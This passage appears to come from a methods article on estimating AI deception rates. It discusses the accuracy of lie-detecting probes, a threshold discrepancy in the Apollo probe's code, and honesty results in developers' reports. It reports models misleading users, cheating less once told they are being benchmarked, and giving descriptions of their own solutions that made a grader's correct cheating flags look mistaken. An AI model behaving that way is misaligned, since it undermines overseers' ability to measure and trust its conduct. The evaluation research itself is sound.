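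A small error in the specificity can therefore change the corrected rate substantially. Suppose the evaluator estimates the specificity from 100 honest errors, and the indicator correctly classifies 90 of them as honest. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity is about 83% to 94%, which gives a corrected rate between about 4% and 19%.

The correction also becomes unstable as an indicator's accuracy approaches chance, because the formula's denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. On the trained model organisms in the study by Cooney and colleagues, the Did-You-Lie probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65, which gives a denominator of 0.30. The Apollo probe's 0.52 gives 0.04, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by 25 points. The unrelated-questions detector's 0.50 gives zero, which leaves the corrected rate undefined.

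A probe's error rates on one kind of lie can't safely be used to correct its results on another. If the Apollo probe has a specificity of 99%, its balanced accuracy implies a sensitivity of about 71% on prompted lies and 5% on trained ones. Suppose it flags 3% of a new model's answers. If its sensitivity is 71%, about 3% of the answers are lies, but if its sensitivity is 5%, half of them are.

A probe's accuracy also varies between similar models. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a wider range of deceptive prompts, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B but rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B. If both models lied equally often, the original probe would probably make Qwen 3.5 look more deceptive, and the retrained probe would probably make Qwen 3.6 look more deceptive.

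The circularity in testing any lie detector also makes its sensitivity and specificity uncertain. For example, MASK's 86.4% agreement with human labels doesn't separate missed lies from false alarms. The figure also comes from older models that lied often, so it may not hold for newer ones. Claude Mythos Preview's lie rate on MASK is 4.6%. A test with 86% specificity would give even a perfectly honest model a lie rate of about 14%, so MASK's specificity on this model must be higher than 86%, but how many lies it misses is unknown.

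If an indicator is at least as likely to flag a lie as an honest error, its false-alarm rate can't be higher than the overall rate at which it flags answers.

### How one threshold changed a detection rate

A detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches, can change greatly with the threshold even if the detector, the model and the lies stay the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe in 2025, reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test while flagging 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues could match this result only by reproducing an apparent discrepancy between the published method and the released code.

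In the published method, a response's score is the average of the probe's readings over all its tokens, and the threshold is the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the threshold at the reading that 1% of tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold as the method describes, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies, down from 96%.

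The two calculations can differ because pooling gives more weight to long responses. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each, with readings of about 0.1, and the other two have five tokens each, with readings of about 0.8. The ten high readings are about 0.05% of all readings, so the pooled threshold stays near 0.1. But 2% of the responses have an average of 0.8, so a threshold that flags only 1% of responses must be about 0.8. A lie with a score of 0.5 would be flagged using the pooled threshold but missed using the per-response one.

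The correction leaves the probe's AUROC unchanged, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies caught. An evaluator who uses this kind of probe to estimate a deception rate should therefore report the rate at several thresholds.

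### Rates in developers' reports

Developers' reports use several knowledge tests, and the same model can look very honest on one and much less honest on another. The results below are for Claude Mythos Preview. The two middle rates come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, and the others come from the system card for Opus 4.8.

| Test | Rate of failure | Evidence that the model knew |
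|---|---|---|
| Denying that it is an AI while playing a human professional | 0% | None collected; the test assumes it knows |
| MASK | 4.6% | Its answers to neutral questions, or a fact in the prompt |
| Going along with a false premise | 20.0% | Its answer when asked about the premise directly |
| Leaving serious problems out of a summary of coding work | 27.6% | None collected; the problems are in the transcript |

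Both the tasks and the knowledge tests differ across the table, so it doesn't show how much of the spread in rates comes from each. Given that spread, a phrase like "the model's deception rate" means little without the name of the test.

The false-premise test uses two questions about each premise. The direct question might be whether a certain effect exists, and the indirect question how people usually apply it. Anthropic describes a model as dishonest if it rejects the premise when asked directly but accepts it when asked indirectly. This comparison is reasonable, though a single direct answer is weaker evidence of belief than several.

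The published score, however, is the share of premises that the model rejects both times. Suppose a model rejects 70 out of 100 premises both times, rejects 20 only when asked directly, and accepts 10 both times. Its score is 70%, but it shows the dishonest pattern on only 20 premises. The other 10 may be sincere false beliefs. Anthropic also made this test harder in April, so the 20.0% can't be compared with results in its earlier system cards.

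In the coding test, the evaluators asked the model to summarize a transcript of work that had partly failed, for example because tests did not pass. A model failed if it left out an important problem, which Opus 4.8 did 3.7% of the time. Anthropic says that the model "misleads the user" in such cases, but the evaluators had supplied the transcript, so the model may not have noticed the problem. The failure is also an omission, which the three-part test does not cover. Anthropic plausibly argues that newer models increasingly notice such problems and still fail to mention them, but the coding test does not measure whether the model noticed.

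Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to meeting the knowledge condition. The model had to report numbers from data that contained errors, using code that handled the errors badly. In the most common failure, the model noticed the questionable code but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to report false numbers in this test.

Which of the two models looks more honest also depends on the test. Mythos Preview does better on MASK and on admitting to being an AI, where Opus 4.8 is truthful in 97% of cases, while Opus 4.8 does better on false premises and coding summaries.

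Other results are average scores rather than rates. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, also from Anthropic, includes scores for "user deception", defined as unprompted and intentional. Two AI investigators tested each model in about 2,900 simulated investigations in total and scored its behaviour on a scale that goes up to 10. The published average combines how often a model deceives with how serious the deception is. For example, 100 investigations scored from 1 to 10 would average 1.18 if two scored 10 and the rest scored 1, but also if 18 scored 2 and the rest scored 1. Counting only scores of 6 or higher as deception would give a rate of 2% in the first case and zero in the second.

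*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic does use the cut-off of 6 for another measure, whether the model treats the situation as a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does, while 6 or higher means that it is connected to a concrete choice. A measure of knowledge also needs to separate a state that is merely detectable from one that affects behaviour. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would change both the rate and what it measures.

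To compare its models with other developers', Anthropic reports results from Petri, an open-source auditing tool that simulates users and software. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and AISI ran the evaluations, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged each transcript for "deception toward the user", among other things. Using judges from three companies reduces the risk that a judge's bias toward its own developer's models skews the scores. But the judges score the transcript, and the test doesn't separately check what the tested model believed.

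Figures from different developers' own reports are even less comparable. xAI's 1.90% for Grok 4.6 is lower than Mythos Preview's 4.6%, but xAI's version of MASK excludes obvious role play. Google's 36.4% for a small training run is the share of shortcuts that a model's reasoning did not mention, and this measure does not include whether the model knew that a statement was false.

A model may also behave differently if it knows it is being tested. In a quick and tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. So Fable 5.2 cheated about 60% as often as Fable 5.1 without the sentence, and about 13% as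 often with it.

The same post describes how a model's false statements can lead a reviewer to dismiss evidence that they are false. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. When peralice skimmed the solutions, the model's descriptions of them made the grader seem mistaken, but the numbers in the descriptions didn't match those in the code. A reviewer who trusted the descriptions would have counted these correct flags as false positives and so underestimated the grader's specificity.

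### What to publish with a rate

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is a record of each approved error, with the raw result from every indicator. Here are three invented examples.

| Approved error | Correct answers to the neutral prompt | Probe score for lying | Right answer in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 50 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | 41 of 50 | 0.22 | No |
| 3 | 27 of 50 | 0.64 | No reasoning available |

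All three errors count as known at a threshold of 50% on the neutral prompt, the first two at 80%, and only the first at 100%. If an error must reach both 80% on the neutral prompt and 0.5 on the probe, only one counts. If meeting either threshold is enough, all three do.

Along with the records, the evaluator has to report the number of outputs, how many were wrong, how many of the wrong ones the raters approved, and how much time the raters had. Readers also need the exact neutral prompt, the sampling settings, and any rule for dropping questions, including which model's answers the evaluator used to apply it. For each indicator, the report should give the sensitivity and specificity, the number of cases used to calculate them, and how the evaluator established what the model believed in those cases. The report should count unresolved cases separately so that readers can calculate the lowest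 and highest possible rates.

Tests also change, so a report should specify the test version, the grading model and whether the questions were public. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic states that it used MASK's public questions, whereas Scale Labs ranks models on the private ones.

Evaluators should also check whether their main conclusion survives other reasonable choices, as Ren and colleagues did for the link between honesty and scale.

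A developer who can't release individual records can still release a few totals that are enough to recompute the main rates. For the model at the start of this section, these are the number of outputs (10,000), the number of approved errors (1,000), the number of neutral samples per question, and the numbers of known errors and known questions at each threshold. If the evaluator used a second indicator, the totals should also include the overlap between the two indicators.
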